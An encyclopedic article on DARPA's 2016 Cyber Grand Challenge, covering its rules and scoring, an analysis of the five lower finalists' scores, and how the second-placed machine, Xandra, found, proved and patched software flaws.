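# Xandra, Rubeus, Galactica, Jima and Crspy: five finalists of DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

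## The contest, its rules and the five teams

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) was a contest for machines that find, prove and patch software flaws without human help. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran it from 2014 to 2016. DARPA called each entrant a cyber reasoning system, meaning the software and hardware that together analyse, attack and repair programs. Seven systems met in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh start-up ForAllSecure, won. Xandra came second, and Mechanical Phish, from the Shellphish team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, came third. Rubeus, Galactica, Jima and Crspy finished fourth to seventh, in that order. DARPA later held a successor, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), in which systems using language models found and repaired flaws in open-source software. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber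 Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) scheduled it from autumn 2023 to August 2025.

DARPA justified the contest by pointing to how slowly people repair software. On the day of the final, DARPA (2016) called the hunt for bugs "still effectively artisanal" and cited estimates that a flaw survives ten months on average before anyone finds and patches it. Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read secrets from the memory of web servers, had lasted nearly two and a half years.

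DARPA borrowed the format from capture the flag, a game that human hackers play at conferences such as DEF CON in Las Vegas. Each team runs the same flawed network services on its own server. Teams score by stealing secrets ("flags") from the other teams' copies while keeping their own copies safe and working. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) banned people from helping a machine analyse a program or write a patch during an event, under threat of disqualification.

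### From 104 teams to seven

Teams could enter through a proposal track, in which DARPA chose teams based on written proposals and paid them to develop their systems, or an open track, in which teams funded themselves. When DARPA published *Cyber Grand Challenge Announces 1st Group of Teams, Final Event* in June 2014, 35 teams had registered, seven of them with funding (DARPA, 2014). Registration stayed open until November, and the total eventually reached 104. According to DARPA (2015), 28 teams took part in the qualifying event on 3 June 2015, after two dry runs.

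In the qualifier, every machine had 24 hours to work on the same 131 unfamiliar programs. Human contests of the period typically set about ten programs over 48 hours. The machines received the programs in compiled form, without source code. For each program, a machine could return a patched version, called a replacement binary, and a proof of vulnerability, which at this stage meant an input that crashed the original.

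In the qualifier, the referees multiplied three marks for each program: one for keeping it working, one for making it secure and one for proving a flaw. According to *House Rules*, the referees' own account of the scoring (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), a perfect entry earned 4 points per program and a perfect defence without any attack earned 2. A machine that only attacked earned nothing, because its replacement program had to stop at least one attack written by the original program's author to score any points.

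Between them, the 28 teams fixed all 590 flaws that the organisers knew of, though individual teams fell well short of that total. Trail of Bits, a security company on the funded track, reported in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that its machine had found flaws in 65 of the programs and rewritten 94, yet it came ninth and missed the final. Three of the seven funded teams reached the final, along with four teams from the open track.

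### DECREE, a deliberately small operating system

Every program in the contest ran on DECREE, the DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment, an extension of Linux that DARPA released in June 2014. Programs get services from an operating system through system calls. Ordinary Linux has hundreds of these, but DECREE had only seven: end the program, send data, receive data, wait for data, allocate memory, release memory and fetch random bytes. It had no files, so a program kept nothing from one run to the next.

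An analysis tool has to model every system call a program can make, so a short list of calls saves a great deal of engineering. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, by a member of the Xandra team, adds that DECREE was also safer, because a system built to attack DECREE programs would be useless if it escaped. Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, reported that many of its members thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the day. Programs written for DECREE could still be intricate, and included chess, a particle physics simulator and small scripting languages. But doing well on them did not show that a machine could handle a web browser or a commercial server.

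The final was played with challenge sets. Each was a network service made of one or more small programs with planted flaws, and every machine had to run and defend it. DARPA had 213 challenge sets written, 131 for the qualifier and 82 for the final.

### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

Two techniques for finding flaws recur in the finalists' accounts. One is fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs and keeping the ones that crash it or reach code that no earlier input reached. Fuzzing is fast and works on fairly large programs, but it gets stuck at checks that random changes will almost never satisfy, such as a password or a checksum.

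Symbolic execution treats the input as a set of unknowns, as in algebra. The tool follows a path through the program, collects the conditions the input must meet at each branch, and uses a solver to find values that meet them all. This gets past the password check, but the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of branches, so the method becomes very slow on large programs.

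Fuzzers and symbolic tools have complementary weaknesses, so the obvious move was to combine them. In Shellphish's version, a fuzzer did most of the searching, and the symbolic tool traced only inputs that the fuzzer had marked as reaching something new. The symbolic tool looked for branches not yet taken, solved for an input that would take them, and passed that input back to the fuzzer. GrammaTech used a free fuzzer named American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) and noted that at least three other teams did too.

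### How the final worked

The final ran for 96 rounds, from just after 09:00 until 18:13 local time, according to the log in *Cyber Grand Challenge*, Lunge Technology's online archive of the contest. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016) allowed about 270 seconds of play per round, with unscored breaks between rounds. To enforce autonomy, DARPA sealed the machines behind an air gap. The organisers removed every wireless device and disconnected every cable that crossed the boundary. Results could come out by a robot or another one-way transfer, but no cable or storage medium could go in.

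The referee added and retired services during the contest. Most rounds had 15 scored services, and each service stayed in play for at least ten rounds. During a round, a machine could submit a replacement binary for any of its own services, a filter to block or alter the network traffic reaching a service, and proofs of vulnerability aimed at particular opponents. The machines never connected to one another directly. The referee launched the attacks, up to ten per round against each opponent's copy of a service, and mixed them with legitimate requests, known as polls, which tested whether the service still worked. The referee hid where each connection came from, so a defender could tell an attack from a poll only by its content.

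Crashing a service was no longer enough. A proof of vulnerability in the final took one of two forms:

- **Type 1, a controlled crash.** The attacking program first agreed two values with the referee. It then had to crash the service with those values in the instruction pointer, the part of the processor that holds the address of the next instruction, and in one other register. Shellphish gives the threshold as control of at least 20 bits of each. This stood in for a remote takeover, since whoever sets the instruction pointer chooses what the computer runs next.
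- **Type 2, a leak.** The attacking program had to extract four consecutive bytes from a page of secret random data that sat at a fixed place in the service's memory and changed at every start. This stood in for the theft of secrets, as with Heartbleed.

When a machine replaced a service, the referee took the service offline for one round, in which it earned nothing, and let the opponents download the new version and search it for remaining flaws. Price and colleagues write that this penalty was meant to imitate real businesses, where downtime is expensive, and to discourage machines from constantly replacing services.

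### The scoring formula

For one service in one round, a machine received

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

and its total was the sum over all services and all rounds.

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and was the lower of a function mark and a performance mark. The function mark was based on the share of the referee's tests that the service passed. The performance mark was based on the service's largest increase in memory use, processor time, response time or file size, with file size given a quarter weight. Overhead of up to 5 per cent did not lower the performance mark, but beyond that the mark dropped steeply.

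Security was 2 if no opponent successfully attacked the service in that round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 + n/6, where n is the number of the six opponents whose copies of the service the machine successfully attacked. A service could therefore earn at most 100 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 400 points in a round.

The opening round shows the formula at its simplest. The blogger fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, extracted the scores of every round from DARPA's published data. Round 0 had ten services, and all seven machines scored 2,000, which is 200 for each working service that nobody had attacked. A later round might look like this invented one, with 15 services:

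| Services | What happened | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Working, no successful attacks either way | 12 × 100 × 1 × 2 × 1 | 2,400 |
| 1 | The machine hits three opponents and its own copy holds | 100 × 1 × 2 × 1.5 | 300 |
| 1 | An opponent's attack succeeds | 100 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 100 |
| 1 | Offline while a replacement goes in | 100 × 0 × 2 × 1 | 0 |
| **15** | | | **2,800** |

Fifteen untouched services would have earned 3,000 points, at the ordinary 200 each. The attack on three opponents added 100 points, and the replacement subtracted 200.

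Whether replacing a service raised a machine's score depended on whether anyone was attacking it. Suppose an opponent hits a service every round, so that it scores 100 points a round. Replacing it forfeits 100 points for one round, but if the patch holds and does not slow the service down, it then scores 200 a round. The machine breaks even after one round back online and is ahead after two. If nobody ever attacks the service, the same replacement loses 200 points and gains nothing. The qualifier had tested every replacement with the program authors' own attacks, but in the final only opponents' attacks counted, so a machine lost no points for a flaw that no opponent could exploit.

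The performance penalty was also meant to push teams towards point patches, which each repair one known flaw, and away from generic defences, which harden a whole program without locating a flaw. Generic defences tend to add work everywhere, so the referees hoped that penalising memory and processor use would discourage them. But the contest programs were so small that a single extra page of memory could ruin a score. To reduce this effect, the organisers padded each program with an unneeded PDF document and a pointless calculation over it. Teams could discover the padding in practice, remove it and use the freed memory and processor time for generic defences. Price and colleagues concede that on small programs the penalty could not enforce point patches.

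The teams also did not know exactly how the referee would measure them. The event plan, dated nine days before the final, gave only a cryptographic hash of the scoring formula, which would expose any later change without revealing the formula itself. Teams had to infer how much a patch would lower their score from practice games against a DARPA "sparring partner". Shellphish reported that these games came unannounced and lasted about half an hour. DARPA withheld the details partly so that nobody could game them. Price and colleagues judged afterwards that the secrecy had left too much ambiguity and that some teams had modelled the performance measures wrongly, so a weak availability score in the final partly reflects a bad guess about the rules.

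### The five teams

The sizes below count the people, leaders included, whom DARPA's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, the programme for the final, lists for each team.

| Machine (place) | Team | Institutions | People | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xandra (2nd) | TECHx | GrammaTech; University of Virginia | 10 | Funded from the start |
| Rubeus (4th) | Deep Red | Raytheon | 11 | Open track |
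| Galactica (5th) | CodeJitsu | University of California, Berkeley; Cyberhaven; Syracuse University | 17 | Funded from the start |
| Jima (6th) | CSDS | University of Idaho | 2 | Open track |
| Crspy (7th) | disekt | Independent capture-the-flag team, Athens, Georgia | 9 | Open track |

The teams varied widely in size. CSDS consisted of Jim Alves-Foss, a professor, and Jia Song, who was a postdoctoral researcher when they qualified. They wrote their own set of tools. TECHx combined a company that sells software analysis with a university group, and the two had already developed a system for hardening programs. Deep Red were engineers at Raytheon, a large defence contractor, and took their name from the company's red logo and from Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. DARPA had described disekt in July 2015 as four people working out of a technology incubator, so the team roughly doubled before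 the final. Headcounts are only a rough guide to effort, because they don't show how many hours each person worked.

The prizes in the final were $2 million for first place, $1 million for second and $750,000 for third. TECHx won $1 million, and the other four teams won nothing. All five had already received substantial support. When DARPA announced the seven finalists, it promised each $750,000 to prepare over the following 13 months. Under the rules, open-track finalists received this as a cash prize for qualifying, while funded teams could not win a prize at that stage and continued on their existing contracts. One such award, which University of Virginia's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge* puts at $719,144, covered the university's work from May 2014 to August 2016. The two members of CSDS, who competed on the open track, had reached the final before receiving any of DARPA's prize money.

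## What the scores show about the five machines

Fewer than 34,000 points separated first place from last, on totals of around 250,000. In *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (2017), Jack Davidson, a University of Virginia computer scientist who helped build Xandra, ranked the seven machines on each of the three scoring factors. His ranks are listed here with the official totals.

| Machine | Points | Security | Evaluation | Availability |
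|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 6th | 6th | 1st |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 1st | 4th | 2nd |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 2nd | 1st | 5th |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 3rd | 3rd | 4th |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 4th | 2nd | 6th |
| Jima | 246,437 | 7th | 7th | 3rd |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 5th | 5th | 7th |

Figures from a rival team, Shellphish, support two of the three columns. Shellphish counted the flags each machine captured, from 402 for Mechanical Phish down to 22 for Jima, and the order matches the evaluation ranks. It also counted how often each machine lost a flag, counting each service at most once per round. That order, from 61 for Xandra to 189 for Jima, matches the security ranks. In *Xandra*, Nguyen-Tuong, Davidson and Hiser (2018) give the same three ranks for their own machine.

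### How availability decided the places

Jima ranked last of the seven finalists at both attack and defence. It still beat Crspy, which ranked fifth at both, by 10,189 points, because Jima kept its services running well and Crspy did not.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much each factor affected a machine's score. The referee scored each machine on 1,422 service-rounds (one service in one round) over the whole final. A machine with perfect availability that nobody attacked, and that attacked nobody, would have earned 200 points per service-round, or 284,400 in total. It lost 100 points for each service-round in which an opponent successfully attacked it, and gained between 17 and 33 points, a sixth of either 100 or 200, for each flag it captured. Adjusting 284,400 for these losses and gains gives an estimated score, and the gap between that and the real score is roughly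 what the machine lost through downtime and slow or broken patches.

| Machine | Lost to attacks | Gained by attacking | Lost through availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xandra | 6,100 | 3,600–7,100 | 20,000–23,000 |
| Rubeus | 8,700 | 4,400–8,800 | 28,000–33,000 |
| Galactica | 10,400 | 6,500–13,100 | 33,000–40,000 |
| Jima | 18,900 | 400–700 | 19,000–20,000 |
| Crspy | 12,700 | 3,500–7,000 | 39,000–42,000 |

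Crspy gained about 9,000 to 12,500 points on Jima through better attack and defence, but lost about 20,000 through poorer availability. Galactica captured almost as many flags as Mechanical Phish, but finished only 1,097 points ahead of Jima because its availability was also poorer.

On this estimate, Mayhem lost fewer than 5,000 points through availability, which is how it won despite ranking sixth at both attack and defence. According to Shellphish, it patched only ten services. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018), Brumley, the head of ForAllSecure, which built Mayhem, explains that keeping the original flawed program might score better than using a patch that added more than 5 per cent overhead, unless someone seemed to be attacking the program.

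The machines lost some of their points in short bursts. In the round-by-round scores that fuzyll extracted, Rubeus's score drops from 2,193 in round 25 to 1,687, then 744, 1,002 and 1,353, before recovering to 2,281 in round 30. If Rubeus had held its round-25 score through those four rounds, it would have finished with almost 4,000 more points, which is more than the 2,693 by which it missed third place and the $750,000 prize.

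Mechanical Phish also had a slump, in rounds 40 to 42, which Shellphish traced to a patch for a single service. After that patch, the measured performance of all the machine's other patched services fell sharply, so it withdrew their patches too and lost points for the downtime. Members of Deep Red and CodeJitsu, the teams behind Rubeus and Galactica, told Shellphish that "cross-talk" between services had affected them as well. It is unclear whether this explains Rubeus's four bad rounds.

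A low availability score did not always mean a bad patch. Price and colleagues, the referees, describe one team whose attacks stole a flag and then trapped the victim's service in an endless loop. The loop used up processor time and could slow every other service on that host. The referees did not determine whether it changed any team's score. Shellphish also found small differences in availability during a service's first round, when no team could yet have fielded a patch. Among the five, the average ranged from 0.9917 for Rubeus to 0.9985 for Jima. Raising Rubeus to Jima's level throughout would add about 1,700 points to its score and leave the order of the five unchanged.

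### The machine that did nothing

fuzyll wanted to know what a machine would have scored if it had connected and then done nothing at all: no patches, no filters, no attacks. For each service in each round, fuzyll's program checked whether any machine had successfully attacked any other machine's copy. If so, the idle machine got 100 points, on the assumption that the attack would have worked on the unpatched original too. If not, it got 200. Availability was taken as perfect, since the idle machine would be running the original programs.

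An idle machine would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place. Of the five machines, only Xandra scored more, by 3,536 points. Rubeus scored 6,741 points fewer than the idle machine, Galactica 10,966 fewer, Jima 12,063 fewer and Crspy 22,252 fewer. Crspy scored less than the idle machine in every round from 27 to 92.

fuzyll stated two caveats. One is that the calculation trusts the organisers' scores, which fuzyll had not been able to audit in full. Outsiders had little means of doing so: Stortz (2017), in *Re: DARPA CGC Recap*, a message to a security mailing list, pointed out that the public data lacked both the code that measured the scores and the operating-system kernel used in the final. The other caveat concerns attacks that arrived too late. If a machine produced a working attack only after every opponent had patched, the attack failed everywhere and left no success in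 the data, yet it would have worked against an idle machine. Firing every submitted attack again at the original programs could settle how often this happened, but fuzyll did not have the time.

The late attacks would make 258,500 too high. It also rests on the assumption that an attack on one machine meant an attack on all, which was not always true and would make it too low. The total implies that the idle machine would have lost flags in 259 service-rounds. Mayhem, with its ten patches, lost them in 160, and even Jima lost them in only 189.

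Mayhem's scores also provide an accidental test of fuzyll's idle score. Mayhem had trouble receiving data in time and stopped acting in the later part of the contest. Shellphish dates Mayhem's last captured flag to round 49. In all 24 rounds from 71 to 94, Mayhem's real score exactly equals fuzyll's idle score.

Shellphish made a similar calculation with a harsher rule. Once any machine had been successfully attacked through a service, Shellphish counted the idle machine as attacked in that round and in every later round the service stayed in play. The idle machine still came third with 255,678 points, but only 1,226 above Mechanical Phish and 3,919 above Rubeus. Shellphish raised a worry much like fuzyll's second caveat, that teams might have held back attacks because all their opponents had patched. It thought this was unlikely to matter much, since Mayhem left most of its services unpatched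 and so offered a target.

Both calculations use the same DARPA data, and neither reruns the final with the idle machine as an eighth player, which would have given the others one more easy target. The gap to Mechanical Phish is small enough for such details to matter, but the gap to Crspy is too large.

### Why patching lost points

Opponents proved a flaw in only 20 of the 82 challenge sets, although every set contained a planted one. Chris Eagle, one of the referees, added in the mailing-list exchange that opponents broke at least five of those 20 through unintended flaws.

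Replacing a service took it offline for a round, so even a flawless patch raised a machine's score only if opponents would otherwise have exploited the service for more than two rounds. Over N such rounds, a machine with otherwise perfect availability and no attacks of its own would earn 100N points from the service without the patch and 200(N − 1) with it. If nobody attacked the service, the machine would lose 200 points by patching it.

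A machine that cannot tell which services are under attack has to decide whether to patch based on the average effect. If a share p of services will be exploited, each for N rounds, patching everything changes the score by an average of 100pN − 200 points per service. This raises the score only when pN exceeds 2. If 20 of the 82 services are exploited, N has to be more than about eight rounds.

N was probably larger than that. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus* records that every service stayed in play for at least 15 rounds, and fuzyll's count gives an average of about 13 attacked rounds for each of the 20 services. A machine that replaced all 82 services once, before the first attack, with flawless patches would have lost 16,400 points to downtime and saved 25,900. It would have finished with about 268,000, ahead of Xandra. Patching everything could therefore have gained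 points despite the downtime rule, but the patches had to be early, effective and nearly free of overhead, and they had to work the first time.

Mechanical Phish, whose builders published the most detail, shows how far real patches fell short. It produced patches for 78 services but had to withdraw ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. A timing bug caused it to submit some patches more than once, and its 107 submissions were second only to Galactica's 108. It lost around 17,000 points to downtime alone.

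Shellphish then recalculated the machine's score under other strategies. If it had kept attacking but never patched, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had patched each service only after launching its own attack on it, it would have scored 271,506 and won. The reason for waiting until then to patch is that opponents have similar tools, so they will probably exploit the same flaw or copy the exploit from the attack traffic. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) report in *Mechanical Phish* that the team dropped this plan a few hours before the contest and chose to patch everything. Shellphish had assumed, based on the qualifier, that opponents would exploit about 70 per cent of services.

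Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017) reached a similar result in *How Shall We Play a Game?* with a method that relied less on hindsight. They built a game-theoretic model of when to attack and when to patch, estimated its parameters from the first 15 rounds, and used it to choose Mechanical Phish's moves in the remaining rounds. They also used the availability scores from each patch's first round to measure how much the patch reduced availability, and withdrew some patches as a result. With these moves, Mechanical Phish would have scored 268,543 and placed second. Like Shellphish's calculations, this result assumes that no opponent would have played differently in response.

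### Davidson's "defensive gains"

Davidson assigned a points value to each machine's defence in a table headed "Defensive Gains". Apart from rounding, each value is the sum of two columns, "Never POVed" and "POVed" (from "proof of vulnerability").

| Machine | Never POVed | POVed | Defensive gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xandra | −13,441 | +15,071 | +1,630 |
| Rubeus | −10,901 | +473 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | −25,385 | +8,188 | −17,197 |
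| Jima | −10,903 | +244 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | −27,971 | +3,280 | −24,690 |

Mayhem, at +8,372, was the only other machine above zero. The machines apparently lost points by defending services that nobody managed to attack and won some back by defending the others, with gains exceeding losses only for Xandra and Mayhem. But the slides don't define any of the columns, so it is unclear what a gain is measured against, whether the losses include those from slow and broken patches as well as downtime, and whether "POVed" means that someone exploited the service anywhere or only that machine's own copy.

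The baseline is most likely an idle machine. Adding Xandra's 1,630 points to Shellphish's idle score of 255,678 gives about 4,700 points less than Xandra's real total, and its 214 captured flags could plausibly account for the difference. The same calculation works for every other machine except Jima, where it is off by about 700 points. If the baseline is an idle machine, Xandra's patches saved 15,071 points on attacked services and lost 13,441 on untouched ones. Rubeus and Jima lost less than Xandra on the untouched services, but their defences recovered almost nothing on the attacked ones.

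### When the machines chose to patch

After the contest the referees interviewed the teams about their strategies. They describe three, under the names Team A, Team B and Team C.

Team A's machine generally replaced a service only after signs of compromise. It then never changed that service again, even when the referee reported that the replacement had zero availability. The team explained that it had made a last-minute decision to remove the logic for responding to poor availability.

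Team B's machine replaced all but three of its services with patched versions, apparently whether or not anyone had attacked them. If a patched service had poor availability, the machine permanently restored the original program. Some of these reversals were mistakes, because the patches were good and the poor availability came from an unrelated service overusing the shared host's processor.

Team C's machine replaced about half its services, again regardless of attacks. When a service's availability score was poor, the machine uploaded another replacement, which took the service offline for another round.

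Price and colleagues judged all three strategies suboptimal. They thought a machine should patch a service when it detects a successful attack, and that this would have scored higher than patching in advance because so few services were under attack. Shellphish also thought this was the best strategy in theory, but gave it up because the team could find no reliable way to tell that an attack had succeeded. The referee's feedback was ambiguous, and replaying recorded traffic against complicated programs often did not reproduce what had happened.

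### What the scoring measured

Only opponents' attacks counted in the final, so an unpatched service that no opponent could exploit got the same security score as a patched one. The referees had dropped the program authors' own attacks after the qualifier because they expected the machines to keep changing their programs, which would soon stop those attacks from working. Price and colleagues later wrote that keeping them might have given teams more reason to defend and shown their patching ability better. They also found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that another team's patch had accidentally introduced, although the rules let every machine inspect its rivals' patches for such flaws.

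fuzyll, having shown that idleness would have paid, still called the design of the game solid, and took the result as a sign of how hard the problem was and how incomplete the machines were. The rules, on this view, rewarded machines that could both prove a flaw and fix it, and few could do that consistently. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey of ways to score cyber defence, uses the same result as a warning that boiling security down to one number can reward bad habits. It allows for another possibility: if automated patching still harmed availability that much in 2016, then leaving the programs alone may have been the right decision, and the score was correct to say so.

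## Xandra: how the second-placed machine worked, and what followed

Xandra was one of only two finalists to outscore an idle machine. According to the Virginia group's page on Xandra, the University of Virginia wrote the software that analysed and patched programs, and GrammaTech wrote the software that proved flaws existed. A diagram in Davidson's slides shows that when the referee released a new service, a bank of fuzzers searched it for crashes while a rewriting system built a hardened replacement. A controller called GameMaster chose which attacks and replacements to submit.

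### Finding a flaw and proving it

The fuzzers ran in groups called pods. Each pod combined several copies of AFL with Grace, GrammaTech's own symbolic execution engine. Other finalists used a similar combination. GrammaTech's account of the contest focuses on how Xandra used recorded network traffic to start the search, an approach the company's engineers thought was unique.

Fuzzers do best when they start from a large and varied set of valid inputs, and the contest supplied one. Each service's author had to write a generator that could produce millions of sample interactions, which the referee used as polls. Every machine could read the traffic reaching its services, so it could soon record thousands of interactions with each one. Most were repetitive, and Grace was too slow to work through them all. Xandra therefore used a modified copy of AFL to run each recording against the service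 and pass on only those that reached new code.

This ran into trouble with services that issue random login tokens. GrammaTech's example is a practice program from DARPA. In the recording, the user sends HELLO, and the server answers OK with the token 5CF98744. The user sends AUTH with the same token, the server accepts it, and the user can then give commands. On replay, the server issues a new token, 49F589F7, but the recorded AUTH message still contains the old one. The server answers ERROR 403 to both that message and the next command. Thousands of different recordings would end at the same error, so the gatekeeper would discard nearly all of them.

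The engineers added a step that looked for text likely to be a token:

suspected tokens = (words in recorded input ∩ words in recorded output) − words in replayed output

The first part finds words that both the user and the server sent in the recording. In the example there is only one, 5CF98744. The server does not send it on replay, so it is probably random. The gatekeeper then tries replacing it with words that the server did send on replay. Replacing it with 49F589F7 changes the answer from ERROR 403 to OK, which matches the recording.

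The new token could be in a different place or have a different length, so the gatekeeper used trial and error, and AFL was fast enough to try thousands of swaps. Some services also output random content unrelated to logging in, so the replay might never match the recording. In those cases, the gatekeeper kept a swap if it reached new code. For services that did not communicate in text, it compared sequences of bytes instead of words.

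A single session could also involve several tokens. Getting past the first might reach only code that other recordings had already covered, so a gatekeeper that checked only for code new to the whole search would stop before reaching the second. Xandra's gatekeeper also tracked coverage for each recording separately, and continued whenever a swap got further into that recording.

Once a pod found a crash, two programs tried to turn it into a proof of vulnerability. Davidson's diagram labels them "Quick Exploit Finder" and "Symbolic Exploit Finder". A third, the "Flag Page Detector", presumably looked for leaks of the secret data that a type 2 proof required. A validator checked the proofs.

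GrammaTech summed up the result as "good defense, good availability, and average offense". The engineer who wrote the account had been responsible for generating exploits, and conceded that some rivals seemed to have done it better. When Xandra found an exploit, it did so very quickly. This was its strength, because an early exploit can earn points in every round until the opponents patch.

Xandra also found a flaw that DARPA's own programmers had not known about, and the audience cheered, according to the University of Virginia's *UVA Computer Scientists Win $1 Million in National Cybersecurity Challenge*. It was probably not the only such find, given the unintended flaws that Eagle counted.

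### Rewriting programs without their source code

Xandra built its replacement binaries with Zipr, a tool the Virginia group had designed for embedded systems, the small computers inside other equipment. Changing a compiled program is hard because its instructions refer to one another by address, and inserting an instruction moves everything after it. A rewriter can correct the addresses it identifies, but it cannot reliably do so for the destinations of indirect branches, which are jumps whose targets the program computes only while running.

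*Zipr* (Hiser, Nguyen-Tuong and Davidson, 2023) describes two earlier ways around this. Some rewriters kept a full copy of the original code in the file, which at least doubled its size. Others left the code where it was and replaced each instruction that needed patching with a jump to new code elsewhere, which then jumped back. These detours, called trampolines, slow a program down if there are many patches.

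Zipr puts trampolines only where an indirect branch might land, because only those addresses have to stay fixed. It packs the rest of the code into the gaps between them. Often the code that belongs at a fixed address fits there, so Zipr drops the trampoline. Sometimes two disassemblers, which translate machine code back into readable instructions, interpret the same bytes differently. Zipr then keeps both interpretations, and the wrong one takes up space but never runs.

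This economy suited the contest, which penalised slow or bulky replacements. According to an earlier paper by Hiser, Nguyen-Tuong and Davidson (2019), also called *Zipr*, a file could grow by 20 per cent before it lost points.

Moving code was also useful for defence. Many attacks reuse fragments of a program's own code, so the attacker has to know where they are. Xandra rearranged blocks of code to change their addresses. This was a version of instruction location randomisation, which the Virginia group had developed in an earlier joint project, according to GrammaTech's *Instruction Location Randomization (ILR) and Just-In-Time Code Reuse*. But opponents could download each replacement and read the new addresses from it, so rearrangement alone could stop an attack written for the original program but not one written for Xandra's version.

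The main defence was selective control-flow integrity. When a function finishes, the program returns to an address stored in memory, and overwriting that address is a classic way to take over a program. Xandra placed a marker byte after each call, where the function should return, using 0x90, an instruction that does nothing. Just before returning, the program cleared the top bit of the stored address, confining the address to the lower half of memory, and read the byte there. If the byte was not 0x90, the program shut down.

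An attacker who tried a type 1 proof by overwriting a return address with the agreed value would usually fail. The program would look for a marker at that address and either find none and stop, or crash while trying to read the byte, so the value would never reach the instruction pointer. But the check accepted any marked location, so an attacker could still send a return to the wrong one.

The defence did not check every indirect branch, because each check took time. The team used formal methods to prove that some branches were safe, and Xandra did not check those. A simple example would be the return from a function that writes nothing to memory and calls no other function, since nothing can overwrite the return address while the function runs.

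Control-flow checks do little against a leak, in which a program may follow its normal path but send out too much data. Xandra also made point patches, using crashes that the fuzzers had found. An analysis tool called Daffy confirmed where the crash occurred and inferred bounds, apparently the memory limits that the program should have stayed within. Zipr could then add a check at that point. These patches are one example of what Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues call a "synergistic interplay between offense and defense". Optimisers made the rewritten program faster to recover some of the time that the checks used. The slides also list network filters and measures to make replacements harder for opponents to analyse.

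Davidson reports only one case of an opponent getting past Xandra's defences, on one service in one round. Yet opponents captured flags from Xandra in 61 service-rounds. In the other 60, the service was most likely running the original program, because Xandra either had not yet replaced it or had gone back to it.

The contest archive supports this reading, because it labels some attacks as having gone "through defenses". In Rogers's entry for one service, a failed attack by Rubeus on Xandra in round 3 has this label. In Schmidt's entry for another, Galactica successfully attacked all six opponents in round 73, and none of those attacks has the label. If the reading is right, Xandra's first place for security owes much to the strength of its replacements, and it lost most of its flags because of timing.

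### Control and computing power

GameMaster selected the replacement binaries, network filters and proofs to submit, and could roll a replacement back. By Davidson's measure of "defensive gains", Xandra lost 13,441 points on the 62 services that were never exploited. Replacing each of them once would have lost it 12,400 points through downtime. If Davidson was comparing Xandra with an idle machine, Xandra probably replaced nearly all of these services without waiting for an attack.

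The team gave 80 per cent of Xandra's computing power to offence, 10 per cent to defence and 10 per cent to management. The defence drew on more than its 10 per cent, since the point patches depended on crashes that the offensive side found. Workers took jobs from a shared pool as they became free, which spread the load and kept one failure from stopping the rest. The team also kept trusted and untrusted workers apart, presumably because some jobs ran opponents' programs.

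Two descriptions of the hardware seem to conflict on the number of processor cores. Davidson's slides list 64 computers with 1,280 cores, 16 terabytes of memory and 128 terabytes of storage. A press release from GrammaTech gives 2,400 cores. It says they powered 210 fuzzing pods, which together could carry out 1.8 million fuzzing operations a second.

The press release's figure of 2,400 is probably a count of virtual processors. The slides list 2,560 of these, two for each physical core and 40 for each of the 64 computers. Sixty computers would have 2,400. The other four may have run the software that managed the cluster, though neither source explains the difference. According to Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, Xandra drew less power than any other finalist.

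### From PEASOUP to Zipr's later uses

Much of Xandra's technology came from PEASOUP, a system for safely running programs from untrusted sources. GrammaTech developed PEASOUP with the University of Virginia, the Georgia Institute of Technology and Raytheon, which later entered the contest with its own machine, Rubeus. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US research agency, funded the work. *Preventing Exploits Against Software of Uncertain Provenance (PEASOUP)* (Melski, 2015) gives the project's dates as August 2010 to November 2013.

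PEASOUP analysed a compiled program and hardened it against attacks on its memory and its handling of numbers. Melski (2012) also claimed in *Preventing Exploits Against Software of Uncertain Provenance* that PEASOUP stopped any attack that injected new code or diverted the program's path, whatever the underlying flaw. GrammaTech planned to build its contest entry on PEASOUP, CodeSonar (the company's commercial analysis tool) and a system called Neptune.

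Independent tests were less flattering. IARPA's *STONESOUP Test and Evaluation Phase 3 Final Report* (2014) measured how often each team's system made a flaw unexploitable without changing what the program did. It tested three groups of flaws:

| Flaws | Target | GrammaTech |
|---|---|---|
| First two classes | 95% | 39.8% |
| Second two classes | 95% | 55.8% |
| Final two classes | 90% | 27.1% |

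GrammaTech's system was compatible with 1,954 of 1,958 test programs, so its problem was protection. Kestrel, a team working on Java programs, scored between 75 and 82 per cent. GrammaTech's system also slowed programs by 18.5 per cent, against a target of 10. A slowdown of that size would have lost points on every service in the Cyber Grand Challenge.

Many of the Virginia group's earlier defences altered a program while it ran. Zipr made its changes beforehand, which used less time and memory. After the contest, the group extended it to larger and more varied software. In *Zipr++*, Hiser, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues dealt with exception handling, the mechanism by which a program recovers from errors. Programs keep tables of return addresses for this purpose, and Zipr previously had to leave those addresses fixed. The group rewrote the tables as well and kept related code close together,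 which cut the average slowdown on a standard set of test programs from 15 per cent to 3.

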